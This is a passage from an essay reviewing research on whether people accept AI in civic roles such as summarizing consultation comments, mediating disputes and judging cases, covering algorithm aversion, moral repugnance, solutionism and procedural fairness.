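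Both sides therefore agree that a large enough advantage in accuracy can overcome people's preference for a human. This qualifies the framework's prediction that people will reject a capable AI in personal matters. It is less reassuring for developers of civic tools, because a clinic can publish how often its diagnoses are correct, but no comparable measure exists for how faithfully an AI mediator has represented a person's reasons for opposing a mosque or a bypass.

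Political views seem likely to provoke the same worry, although Longoni and colleagues tested only medicine. People often base their views on experiences they think others do not share. For example, a shopkeeper might oppose a traffic scheme because her supplier can deliver only at 8 a.m. An AI summarizer might correctly count her letter under "business concerns" but omit the delivery time, the one fact she wanted the council to know.

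Politics also affects how competent people think an AI is. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people talked with AI assistants instructed to take on particular opinions and personalities. People found the assistants that shared their opinions more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, while matching their personality had little or no effect. In politics, then, people's judgments of an AI's capability partly reflect whether it agrees with them. An AI mediator cannot gain trust by agreeing with its users because it has to serve people who disagree with one another, and a depolarizing chatbot cannot because its purpose is to challenge the user.

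Personalizing the tool may not win people over either. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) compared AI advice with and without tailoring to a person's context. Tailoring changed people's decisions and raised their average rating of the AI's influence on them from 4.46 to 5.20, but it had no detectable effect on any of seven other measures of how they saw the AI. In Longoni's study, by contrast, reading that the care was personalized was enough to remove participants' resistance. A chatbot that tailors its political arguments may become more effective without becoming more popular, and users who notice its influence might object to being influenced.

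### What the framework predicts for civic tasks

The meta-analysis offers no direct evidence on civic repair, so the entries below are inferences from how people see similar tasks.

| Task | Do people think AI is better at it? | Does it call for personal treatment? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | Uncertain | Little | Acceptance if people trust its accuracy |
| Summarizing comments | For speed, yes; for understanding, doubtful | Little to officials, more to commenters | Officials accept it, commenters are wary |
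| Mediating a quarrel | Probably not | A great deal | Aversion |

Fact-checking is the task most like the estimates in Logg's experiments. Whether a council's spending rose last year does not depend on who is asking, so people have little need for personal treatment, and their trust in an AI checker should depend on how accurate they think it is. But people can easily lose confidence in its accuracy. The residents in the Cambridgeshire dialogue already knew that ChatGPT makes errors, and people may be quick to call a checker incompetent when it contradicts their own side.

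The people who run a public consultation and those who respond to it can view the same AI summarizer differently. MIT Sloan gives the example of hiring, where a recruiter may see résumé screening as an impersonal task that suits AI, while an applicant sees the application as highly personal. A planning officer with 9,500 responses is in the recruiter's position, since people tend to favor AI for sorting large amounts of data. A resident who spent an evening writing one of those responses is closer to the applicant. Asking officers whether the tool is acceptable will therefore tend to give too optimistic an answer.

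Mediating a quarrel meets neither condition. It resembles therapy, which MIT gives as an example of a task where people want a human who can recognize their circumstances. The people in a quarrel must also decide whether to act on what the mediator proposes. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* describes a meta-analysis in which people strongly preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but not when they were only judging it as outsiders. A poll about AI mediation might therefore find less opposition than an AI mediator would meet from two neighbors in a dispute.

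Drafting group statements on issues like the voting age, as the Habermas Machine does, probably requires less individual attention than mediating a dispute over a fence. Participants in the machine's trials slightly preferred its statements to a human mediator's, so aversion to AI could keep people from using a tool whose work they would like.

### Where perceived ability and real ability part

The framework depends on what people believe about AI, and those beliefs can be wrong. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports two experiments in which everyone read identical medical advice. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, if they thought an AI had produced it, alone or with a physician. This conflicts with Longoni's finding that resistance disappears when AI only supports a human,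 so a council should not assume that adding a human reviewer will reassure residents.

People may also misjudge the human alternative. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found in five experiments with 2,699 participants that people resist medical AI partly because it seems a black box, while they wrongly believe they understand how doctors decide. Residents may be just as mistaken about how an officer reads a letter after reading hundreds of others that week.

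An AI tool can work on people who dislike AI. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested one that helped people write personalized scenarios about policy risks, to make distant risks feel closer. Among participants with an unfavorable view of AI, it made the risks feel closer than a standard written scenario did, by 0.53 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.81). The effect on their attitudes was smaller and could be due to chance. Many of these participants might never have opened the tool outside the study.

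Acceptance of AI can also have little to do with how capable people think it is. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who know less about AI are usually more open to using it. They were more likely to see it as magical, but not as more capable. This fits the stronger aversion that Qin and colleagues found in countries with more education and internet use. Explaining how a civic tool works might therefore make some residents less keen on it, although those who remained willing would better understand what they were accepting.

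Some objections concern the consequences of failure more than its likelihood. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, found that more conservative people were less comfortable with AI, apparently because they saw it as riskier. This political divide was small and appeared only for tasks in which failure would be serious. In a first experiment with 400 people, social conservatism alone explained 1% to 4% of the differences in comfort. The framework doesn't account for the stakes of a task, but they could matter in civic work, where residents might accept an AI summary of comments about park benches but reject one of comments about a homeless shelter.

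Other objections are not about how well the tool works. *Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools* names five sources of resistance: opacity, emotionlessness, rigidity, autonomy and group membership. The objection to rigidity is close to the worry about personal treatment, but better accuracy will not reassure someone who feels that an autonomous machine threatens their control or is not one of us. Dietvorst and colleagues report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust it even slightly, which suggests that some of them object to a lack of control as well as to errors.

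*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reviews research in which people favored human involvement even without evidence that it improved results. It also reports a study by Gillespie and colleagues in which institutional safeguards, perceived risks and benefits, and people's understanding of AI explained more of their trust in it than their views of its performance did. If a council uses AI to summarize residents' comments, better accuracy figures will therefore not satisfy residents who want to know who is responsible when it fails, or who think a person should read what they wrote.

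## Moral objections and the wish for human remedies

Some residents would want a person to read their letters even if an AI summarizer never made a mistake. Better software cannot satisfy them because they object on principle. To estimate how common such objections are, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults which of 940 occupations they would hand over to AI.

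### Jobs the public would keep for humans

Each respondent rated ten randomly chosen occupations. After reading an official description of each job, they said whether they would support AI assisting workers with their core tasks, and whether they would support AI taking over those tasks completely. They answered once for today's AI and once for an imagined AI that outperforms humans at a much lower cost. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that support for full automation rose from 30% of occupations with today's AI to 58% with the imagined one. For AI as an assistant, HBS Working Knowledge's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) reports 94% support with today's AI and nearly 96% with the imagined one.

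Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance is performance-based, because support rose so far when only the AI's ability and price changed. To find the exceptions, they developed a measure of moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a particular job is wrong in itself, whatever the benefits. Respondents rated their agreement with seven statements, including one that machines should never do the job, however good AI gets, and one about feeling betrayed on learning that AI was doing it.

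Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) explain how Friis and Riley scored occupations in *Morally Repugnant AI?*, a seminar at a New Zealand university. Friis and Riley averaged each person's seven answers into a score from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, then averaged the scores of everyone who rated an occupation. An occupation was off limits if the whole 95% confidence interval around its average lay above 4, permissible if the whole interval lay below 4, and ambivalent if the interval included 4. About 12% of occupations were off limits, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Search Engine Journal's *The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers' Jobs* reports scores of 5.91 for clergy and 5.86 for childcare workers, against 2.31 for search marketing strategists.

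The 12% probably leaves out some jobs that the public leans against automating. The survey collected 23,570 ratings for 940 occupations, so only about 25 people judged each one. If the ratings for a job had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the confidence interval would extend about 0.7 points either way, and the job would need an average of about 4.7 to count as off limits. Clergy are well above that, but a job averaging 4.4 would usually be classed as ambivalent.

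HBS Working Knowledge describes people as ambivalent about nearly 42% of occupations, from nuclear reactor operators to bakers. That is the share left after subtracting the 58% with majority support for automation, so it presumably includes the 12% where people condemn automation outright. In the remaining 30% or so, people don't condemn automation outright, but they don't support it even if AI were better and cheaper. Some may not have believed that AI could be better. Someone who cannot picture a machine running a reactor safely will say no when asked to imagine one, and their doubt about its performance then looks like a moral objection.

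*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* measures opposition by person rather than by occupation, and its results are less encouraging for developers. Across two studies of four uses of AI, most participants did not oppose the technology, but most of those who did said they would not change their view even if AI proved beneficial. An earlier version of the paper found that most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded the risks and benefits. The two sets of results are compatible, since a tool may have majority support while the residents who object to it at a council meeting do not care how accurate it is.

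Survey respondents can easily say, though, that no evidence would change their minds. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) describes a stricter test, registered in May 2026 and planned for about 1,500 Americans. Participants choose between human decision-makers and an AI system, either for judging court cases or for controlling weapons. The AI's advantage rises in steps from 1% to 100% on performance, equal treatment and cost. Anyone who rejects the AI at every step on all three measures counts as a "never-switcher."

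Chan and Kurtis also set aside $100 for a group that campaigns against AI in the relevant field. Participants can raise or lower the donation, but only by giving up some or all of their own bonus, which shows how much their opinion is worth to them. The same method would work for opinions about an AI mediator.

### Why some uses are repugnant and others are not

The economist Alvin Roth calls a transaction repugnant when everyone taking part is willing but other people think it should not be allowed, on moral or religious grounds. This differs from disgust. The idea comes from economics and sociology and helps explain why societies forbid some trades, such as organ sales. Stanford University (2026) lists surrogacy and physician-assisted suicide among Roth's examples. An AI mediator could meet the same objection. Two neighbors might both want to use one to settle a fence dispute, while a third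 resident thinks the town should not offer it to anybody.

Repugnance can depend on a narrow detail. As Roth observed in an earlier paper, California law allowed people to kill horses, but not if they knew or should have known that someone would eat the meat. Horse meat in pet food apparently remained legal. Objections to AI can depend on equally narrow details. Participants in the British transport workshops accepted AI for analysing letters but resisted it for answering them.

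Objections based on principle may not be permanent. Marginal Revolution's *Repugnant Economics* (2026) gives the example of acting, which people considered repugnant for more than 2,000 years. Roman actors could not vote or hold office, and courts did not trust their oaths. In this account, acting became respectable when people stopped seeing it as renting out one's body and began seeing it as a skill that takes intelligence and training. Evidence about costs and benefits would not have been enough. If the same is true of AI, the objections of 2026 might fade over decades, but accuracy figures alone are unlikely to speed this up.

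### Mediators and community organizers

The off-limits occupations have caregiving, emotional labor, public speaking and spiritual leadership in common. Community organizers speak in public and spend much of their time listening to people's troubles, so they are probably off-limits too. Mediators are harder to place. Calming two angry people is emotional labor, but setting an agenda, keeping both sides to the rules and drafting an agreement are closer to the work of clerks and transportation planners, which people would let AI do.

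Like mediators, school psychologists help people through conflicts. Friis and Riley place school psychologists in a "moral friction zone," where AI can do the work but people reject its use. Mediators probably also score above the neutral point, though perhaps not by enough to count as off limits. This is a guess based on the similarity between the two jobs.

An occupation may also be too broad a unit for judging civic tools, because nobody is proposing that software do everything a mediator does. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to generative AI and why, and found that people used it for some parts of their jobs but not others. One academic would use AI to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because that "wouldn't be my contribution." A marketer would use it for infographics but not for pictures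 of products on sale, because customers need to trust those. By the same reasoning, a town might reject an "AI mediator" but accept a draft agreement that a human mediator had produced with AI.

People seem to find uses of AI closer to politics about as unacceptable as its use in personal care. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), people rated using AI to run elections, including vote counting, about as acceptable as relying on AI for medical advice without a human professional. Both scored only slightly higher than a robot that cares for an elderly parent, and well below AI that evaluates employees and decides on promotions. Counting votes involves no caregiving, so care and emotion can't be the only things people want to reserve for humans.

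### Objections to a machine that maximizes

In 2018, Bigman and Gray found that people thought it more permissible for a human than for an algorithm to make moral decisions. The usual explanation, summarized in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026), is that people think morality requires a human mind capable of understanding and compassion. But Bigman and Gray did not show that aversion to machines grows as a decision becomes more morally significant. Dietvorst and Bartels tested this in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs* and proposed another explanation.

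One argument is that people expect an algorithm to maximize, which means taking one outcome set in advance, such as money saved or lives saved, and doing whatever is predicted to produce the most of it. Many algorithms do work this way. Moral philosophers would call it a form of consequentialism, the theory that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Most people also care about rules, such as telling the truth, which they think should hold even when breaking them would produce a better result. They object to maximizing when a decision involves a moral trade-off, in which gaining more of one good means less of another and somebody may lose money, freedom or rights.

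Dietvorst and Bartels first asked 707 people about seven decisions that a health insurer makes, from sending out advertisements to covering a prescription. For every decision, people thought an algorithm was more likely than an employee to maximize outcomes, by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. Another 706 people said how likely they would be to change insurers if an algorithm took over one of these decisions. On a scale from 1 (would not switch) to 5 (would switch), the average was 1.81 for advertisements and 3.38 for prescriptions, the decision people saw as the most morally relevant.

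These answers could still reflect doubts about performance, so Dietvorst and Bartels told about 600 other people that a human and an algorithm were equally accurate. Participants considered six choices between two groups of people, such as which group should receive store coupons and which a helicopter should rescue from a flood. The more strongly they felt that a choice was a matter of right and wrong, the more they preferred the human. This held after controlling for how important people thought the choice was, so high stakes alone do not explain the objection.

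In the most informative experiment, 1,605 people read that an insurer had promoted the employee who decided which medicines to cover. The replacement was either a new employee or an algorithm. Some participants also read that the insurer would train the replacement to decide only by weighing measurable costs and benefits. The table shows how likely participants were to switch insurers, on the same five-point scale, excluding those who failed a comprehension check.

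| Who decides | No such training | Trained to maximize |
|---|---|---|
| New employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Training the employee to maximize made people much more likely to leave, while training the algorithm made little difference, presumably because people already assumed it would maximize. The gap between algorithm and employee fell from 0.81 points to 0.42 when both had the same training. About half of the objection to the algorithm therefore seems to be about how people think it decides. The other half could come from a feeling that machines should not make such decisions, or from a hope that the employee would bend the rules in a deserving case.

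The Habermas Machine is a maximizer in this sense, since it uses a simulated election to pick the statement it predicts the group will like most. A resident who thinks religious freedom should not depend on what the group will endorse might accept that method for a cycle lane but refuse it for a dispute over a mosque. The objection would also apply to people, such as the persuaders in Walter's immigration trial, whose bonus for changing opinions makes them similar to the insurer's trained employee. A social media platform that reordered its feeds would have an additional problem, because people may suspect that it is really maximizing profit.

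Moral concerns usually compete with other considerations. Search Engine Journal describes a conjoint experiment in which Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson asked 9,000 people whether a human or an algorithm should approve a loan, or decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. Even with performance taken into account, people modestly preferred the human, by 4.3 percentage points for the loan and 7.6 points for the defendant. Among people who believed that algorithms were better at these tasks, 54% chose the algorithm for the loan and 56% for the defendant, so some still wanted a person to decide.

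### AI as a checker of rules

People who dislike AI deciding what is right might still accept it for checking that others follow rules people have already agreed on. Nyilasy and colleagues tested this in five experiments. In one, 299 people read about a bank that paid its executives according to profit and had put either an AI or a human in charge of making sure it acted ethically. On a seven-point scale, people rated the AI version 5.24 on average and the human version 4.21, a difference of 0.73 standard deviations. They also thought the AI was less likely to have ulterior motives.

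The advantage was smaller in other settings, at 0.26 standard deviations for a company that made athletic shoes. When the researchers told participants that the checker had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines, people became less willing to buy from the company but still suspected the human more than the AI.

In the earlier experiments, each person saw either the AI or the human. In the last one, 302 people compared the two directly on a scale from 0 (the human would be more ethical) to 100 (the AI would be). The average was 46.9 for checking compliance, close enough to the midpoint to be a tie, and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be, which clearly favors the human. In 52% of their explanations, participants who judged the rule-making role said that moral situations are too complex or emotional for AI, compared with 33% for checking compliance.

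The scenarios probably favor AI, because the company's executives stood to gain by cheating. But residents who suspect that officials have already made up their minds may see their council much like those executives. They might welcome an AI that checks whether a consultation summary has left out an objection, if people wrote the standard it uses. Friis and Riley's results suggest some caution, since their moral friction zone also includes fraud examiners, whose job is to look for rule-breaking. Their results may differ because respondents were judging the replacement of an entire occupation, including the decision to accuse someone.

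### From technological fix to solutionism

All these experiments compare a machine with a person who does the same job. Some people object instead that citizens should settle their differences themselves and not hand the task to anyone's tool.

The argument goes back to Alvin Weinberg, an American nuclear scientist, who asked in 1966 whether engineers could get around social problems by turning them into technological ones. Hight and Norbisrath recount in *The social nature of technology fixes* (2021) that his examples included the intrauterine device, which he thought could limit population growth without anyone having to persuade people to want fewer children. Such a fix was attractive because it would work "without requiring a change in the individual's social attitudes."

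The idea has since gained a bad reputation, partly because of cases where a technical remedy left the underlying problem in place. A copper smelter in Montana installed a device in 1923 that cut its arsenic emissions to about a third. The company sold some of the captured arsenic for insecticide and left the rest on the site, and in 1987 the government had to move the residents of a nearby town. Critics of methadone complained that it left heroin users addicted to a different drug. Critics of Golden Rice, which was engineered to supply vitamin A, said it drew attention away from poverty and political instability, the real causes of malnutrition. In 2004, Lisa Rosner wrote that "technological fix" had become a dismissive phrase.

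Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, went further in his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. He used the word "solutionism" for the habit of treating complicated social situations as neatly defined problems with computable answers. In the arsenic case, people agreed that arsenic in the air was a problem and disputed only whether the device had solved it. Morozov argues that solutionists often get the problem itself wrong, and that some of the friction they want to remove is worth keeping. Political disagreement is a likely example. Using a chatbot to move people toward the middle of an opinion scale assumes that distance from the middle is the problem, but a person at the end of the scale may be right.

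Tools for civic repair fit Weinberg's idea only partly, because he wanted to leave attitudes alone and these tools aim to change how people feel about one another. Reordering a feed comes closest to a pure fix, since users need not do anything or even know about it. The Habermas Machine takes much more effort to use, so the objection that citizens should do the work of citizenship is weaker against it than against the reordered feed.

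Hight and Norbisrath think technological fixes do not deserve their bad reputation. They regard fixes as neither good nor bad in themselves, and point out that eyeglasses are a technological fix. On their account, the trouble starts when people expect a tool to solve the part of a problem that lies in human behavior, then blame the tool when it fails. Facebook, for example, lets people keep in touch over long distances but does not remove the difficulty of forming close relationships.

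By this reasoning, a town has no grounds to reject an AI mediator merely for being technical, though it should not expect the mediator to restore trust by itself. The defense is sound, but it doesn't address the worry that a cheap fix will displace a slower remedy. For example, a council with a good AI summary of residents' comments might decide that it no longer needs to hold the public meeting.

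### What people say when they would not build a tool

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 Americans of varied ages and ethnic backgrounds to imagine new tasks for an AI much like today's and for a far more capable one five to ten years away. Participants picked the task they thought AI would change most. They then described the benefits and harms of building a tool for that task and of never building it, and said whether it should be built.

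Participants' verdicts depended more on what they expected to happen without the tool than with it. Some raised concerns about technological solutionism, and participants disagreed about how AI would affect human potential and about the value of human work. The question order may have exaggerated the main result, because people answered the questions about not building the tool just before giving their verdict. Still, the result suggests why residents and officials can disagree about a comment summarizer. A resident who imagines a planner reading every letter with care thinks nothing would be lost by refusing the tool, while an officer with 9,500 letters to read knows what handling them without it would involve.

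In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) showed 197 participants five possible uses of AI each, either jobs such as lawyer, elementary school teacher and government benefits interviewer, or personal health tools such as a nutrition planner. Participants said whether developers should build each one, why, and what would change their mind. The researchers used a language model to help sort the reasons into cost-benefit reasoning ("it would save time") and rule-based reasoning ("it would be wrong for a machine to do this").

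People reasoned from rules more often when they found a use of AI unacceptable. One such rule was that certain work needs a human, either for empathy or for the interaction itself. People accepted AI more readily as a personal tool than in jobs, and they disagreed more about the jobs. Participants familiar with AI ethics were among the less accepting, so a lack of knowledge about AI does not fully explain this kind of opposition.

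The link between rules and rejection does not show which comes first. A person might reject an AI teacher because they believe teachers must be human, or they might dislike the idea at once and look for a rule afterwards. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* favors the second explanation, because participants' opinions of its four quite different uses of AI seemed to reflect a single underlying moral attitude. If the dislike came first, a developer who answers the stated reason, for example by telling participants that a human supervises the tool, may then hear another reason.

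### An evolved bias, or a taste for the natural

Some writers think people are wrong to prefer social remedies. An essay on Human Progress, a website optimistic about technology, draws on the psychologist William von Hippel to argue that humans evolved to solve problems by cooperating, sharing and enforcing rules, because invention was slow for most of our history. The essay claims that people therefore respond to climate change by calling for restraint and overlook technologies that might do more. It adds that sacrifice feels righteous, while solving a problem through innovation "seems like cheating."

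No experiment supports this argument, and it predicts more opposition than exists. A general bias against technical remedies should make people wary of them everywhere, but Friis and Riley's respondents would let AI take over most occupations if it were better and cheaper. An evolutionary origin also would not show that the preference is mistaken. If people evolved to build trust by dealing with one another, that may be a good way to build it.

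Experiments on climate technology suggest a more specific explanation, that people prefer remedies they see as natural. A team led by University of Colorado Boulder researchers asked 1,000 Americans about ten remedies, including tree planting, solar power, nuclear power and carbon capture. According to Nautilus' *How Our Attraction to Natural Fixes Can Stymie Climate Progress* (2026), how natural a remedy seemed predicted support better than perceived risks, benefits, fear or familiarity did, among supporters of both political parties.

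The researchers then described four of the remedies to a separate group in ways that stressed their natural side. They presented carbon capture, for instance, as a technology that mimics how plants take carbon from the air. Support rose for all four, though it rose less for solar power. If a one-sentence description can change people's minds, their objection was probably not a settled principle.

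The climate experiments can't establish that people reject AI mediators because talking to a person feels natural and talking to a machine does not. They did not involve AI, and participants rated solar panels as fairly natural, so people can see a technology as natural. More importantly, all ten remedies were physical measures such as planting trees or generating clean power. None required people to consume less, which is the social remedy people prefer according to the Human Progress essay.

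The evidence that people prefer social remedies to technical ones is weak. Dietvorst and Bartels compared a human and an algorithm that did the same job, and the participants in *Particip-AI* compared having a tool with not having it. Neither study asked people to choose between a social and a technical remedy for the same problem that were said to work equally well. For example, a fair test might describe two hostile neighborhoods and let people choose between an AI mediator and a year of shared dinners, with the same promised results. It would also have to say who must attend the dinners, because people may admire a social remedy mainly when others have to make the effort.

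Hight and Norbisrath describe a medical treatment that demands effort from the people who choose it. Doctors have known for a century that a diet very low in sugar and carbohydrates can help children with epilepsy that drugs do not control. Of the children who start the diet, 10% to 15% have no seizures a year later, and another 30% or so have far fewer. But 40% to 50% give it up within six months because it is too difficult or does not help enough, and most parents never try it.

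## Fair procedure, voice and legitimacy

A resident might believe that an AI tool reads letters accurately and see nothing immoral in using one, yet still object that nobody at the council heard her. Her complaint is about procedural fairness, the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision rather than what it decides. Psychologists have studied procedural fairness since the 1970s, with much of the work on courts and workplaces. More recently, researchers have tested how it changes when an AI system makes the decision or helps a human make it.

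### Why people care about procedure

People accept an unwelcome decision more readily when they think the procedure was fair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reviews evidence that people who feel a court treated them fairly are more likely to recognize its authority and accept its ruling. Suppose a council refuses two householders permission to build an extension. One gets a letter with no explanation. The other speaks at a hearing, learns that the council applied the same rule to her neighbors, and receives written reasons. The second is more likely to accept the refusal.

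Her hearing gave her voice, the chance to be heard by whoever decides. Voice helps only if people feel someone listened. Studies cited by Chen and colleagues found that participation has to seem meaningful, and that speaking up can even make people feel less fairly treated when they have little influence. A consultation that invites comments and then ignores them could leave the people who commented feeling worse treated than those who didn't.

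Reasons matter most to the people a decision goes against. The reasons have to seem sincere and adequate, and specific explanations work better than vague ones. Gerald Leventhal's 1980 criteria for fair procedure include consistency, accuracy, freedom from bias and a way to correct mistakes. People judge a procedure on several of these criteria at once, so a council that answers every letter politely can still seem unfair if it makes an exception for one developer.

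Researchers explain the value of a fair procedure in two ways. The error-correction account, which goes back to John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's *Procedural Justice* (1975), is that people want some control over the result, and a hearing or an appeal lets them supply facts and catch mistakes. The respect account, from Allan Lind and Tom Tyler's *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), is that a hearing shows people that the authority regards them as members of the community whose views count. Lind and two colleagues found evidence for the respect account in 1990, when people who had a chance to speak judged a decision fairer even though they spoke too late to change it.

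The two accounts have different consequences for AI. If people want hearings and appeals only to catch mistakes, they should care less about them as AI becomes more accurate, and developers could answer the objection by reducing errors. If people want respect, they would still want a hearing even if the AI never made a mistake.

### A test with job seekers

Few experiments could tell the accounts apart, because most kept the AI's performance fixed or asked outsiders to judge decisions about other people. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, varied procedure and performance separately. They asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose, eight times each, which of two imaginary hiring systems they would rather have judge their application.

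The systems varied randomly in six features. The AI either decided alone, screened applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. Each system wrongly rejected about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The other four features were present or absent: an explanation of the decision, the option of a human evaluation from the start, a second look by a human after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias. The table shows how much each change raised a system's chance of being chosen, averaged over the other features.

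| Change to the hiring system | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides among those the AI passes, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human takes a second look after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
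| An independent body audits for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued having a human make the final decision about as much as removing two-thirds of the errors. They valued the bias audit least, perhaps because it examines the whole system and gives a rejected applicant nothing to use.

If the second look is useful only for reversing wrongful rejections, as the error-correction account holds, it should be worth three times as much when the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants as when it rejects 10%. Since its average value was 15.6 points, its value would have to rise from about 8 points to about 23, but it hardly changed. A nonsignificant difference alone would not have shown this, because a study can miss a real difference. Wang and colleagues therefore decided in advance to treat a shift of less than 5 points in either direction as negligible, and tested whether they could rule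 out anything larger. They could rule out a shift of more than 3 points for the second look and for the option of a human from the start. The shifts for the audit and the explanation were also within the 5-point limit.

Human decision-making was the exception, but it did not fit the error-correction explanation either. Its advantage over AI alone was 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20% and 23.9 points at 30%. If anything, people valued a human less when the system made the most errors, though the drop was not significant under a different statistical model. Applicants also slightly preferred a human who saw everyone over one who saw only those the AI had passed. That preference did not grow with the error rate, even though only a human who sees everyone can pass an applicant the AI would reject.

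These results are evidence against a simple error-correction account, but they do not prove that people want respect. Applicants may have doubted that a second look would work well in such an error-prone system. They may also have taken the offer of a second look as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate suggested. The lowest error rate tested was 10%, so the experiment can't show whether people would still want an appeal from a nearly perfect system. Applicants also gave up nothing to get these features in the experiment, while a real appeal takes time and effort and may fail.

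Bansak and Paulson's experiment on loans and pretrial release also supports the conclusion that people care a great deal about accuracy but don't treat it as a substitute for a human decision. Respondents kept a modest preference for a human. That preference was far larger in the hiring experiment, at about 27 points, possibly because the job seekers imagined a system judging them, while Bansak and Paulson's respondents judged decisions about other people. The experiments also differed in their subjects and designs, so comparing them can't show whether this explains the gap.

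### Human and AI judges

Chen and colleagues tested whether people see an AI judge as less fair than a human one, and whether a better procedure could close that gap. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read about a man who loses his case. An arbitrator refuses him a refund for a $2,500 camera, a court keeps him in jail before his trial on a drug charge, or he receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Some participants read that a human had decided the case and others that an algorithm had, and both were described as highly competent.

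The researchers also varied the procedure. John either had a hearing or did not, and in the AI version of the hearing he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. The reasoning was either easy to follow, so anyone could work out how much each factor counted, or too complex to describe in simple terms. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

On average, participants rated the AI's procedure 0.47 points lower than the human's. A hearing and an understandable decision each raised ratings by about 0.3 points. The gap between human and AI was slightly larger for the manslaughter sentence than for the camera, but the difference could be due to chance. The lack of a clear difference is a little surprising, since Dietvorst and Bartels found that people object more to algorithms as decisions become more morally significant.

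In March 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the case about jail before trial. This time the gap was 0.58 points. The table shows average ratings calculated from the coefficients of their statistical models.

| Judge | No hearing | Hearing | Reasoning hard to follow | Reasoning easy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.94 |
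| AI | 4.08 | 4.30 | 4.06 | 4.32 |

Neither a hearing nor clear reasoning alone closes the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges. People still rate an AI judge that grants a hearing below a human judge who does not. Together, the two improvements add about 0.58 points, the size of the gap, so an AI judge that offers both seems about as fair as a human judge who offers neither. A human judge who offers both stays well ahead, because the improvements help human judges at least as much.

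Whether this counts as closing the gap depends on the realistic alternative. Chen and colleagues point out that many human proceedings involve no hearing and that an AI might provide one more cheaply. Planning officers similarly can't hold 9,500 conversations, so the alternative to an AI that responds to residents is an officer who has little time for each letter.

The experiment found no clear difference between how much a hearing raised the human judge's ratings and how much it raised the AI's. Some critics think a machine cannot give anyone a real hearing. An essay in The Nation (2026), for example, argues that robot judges only compute and cannot reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument. If most people shared this view, the hearing should have done little for the AI's ratings. But participants were reading about John's hearing, and someone who has to plead with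 a computer for their own freedom may feel differently.

Chen and colleagues also asked participants how accurate and thorough they thought the judge was, whether the judge understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had a good opportunity to state his case (voice). They then estimated how much of the fairness gap each belief explained. Accuracy accounted for 29%, thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12% and voice for 2%. This suggests that better evidence of an AI judge's accuracy could shrink the gap. But the estimates assume that no unmeasured trait, such as a general dislike of technology, affects both people's beliefs about the judge and their fairness ratings. The researchers adjusted for trust in legal authorities but could not rule out other traits.

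A hearing improved the ratings of both human and AI judges, so it is valuable even though voice accounts for only 2% of the gap between them. Henning and Langenbach found in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons similarly makes public decisions in government offices seem fairer.

Much of the research on whether people see algorithms as fair concerns decisions about individuals. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviews 39 studies with more than 25,000 observations. Eleven of the studies dealt with criminal justice and seven with work, mainly hiring, and 23 took place in the United States. Most looked at whether outcomes were fair, and fewer looked at procedure. Some computer scientists took "procedural fairness" to mean only whether an algorithm uses sensitive information such as race, while social scientists included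 matters such as consistency and the chance to have a decision reversed, so two studies can disagree about procedural fairness because they measured different things.

### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists use three kinds of legitimacy to judge political decisions that affect whole communities, such as where to build wind turbines. Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens can take part and whether decision-makers respond to them. Throughput legitimacy depends on the process between the citizens' input and the decision, including how open and fair it is. Output legitimacy depends on whether the results are good. A consultation on a bypass could have high input legitimacy because everyone had a say, low throughput legitimacy because nobody could find out how the council used the comments, and high output legitimacy because the road worked.

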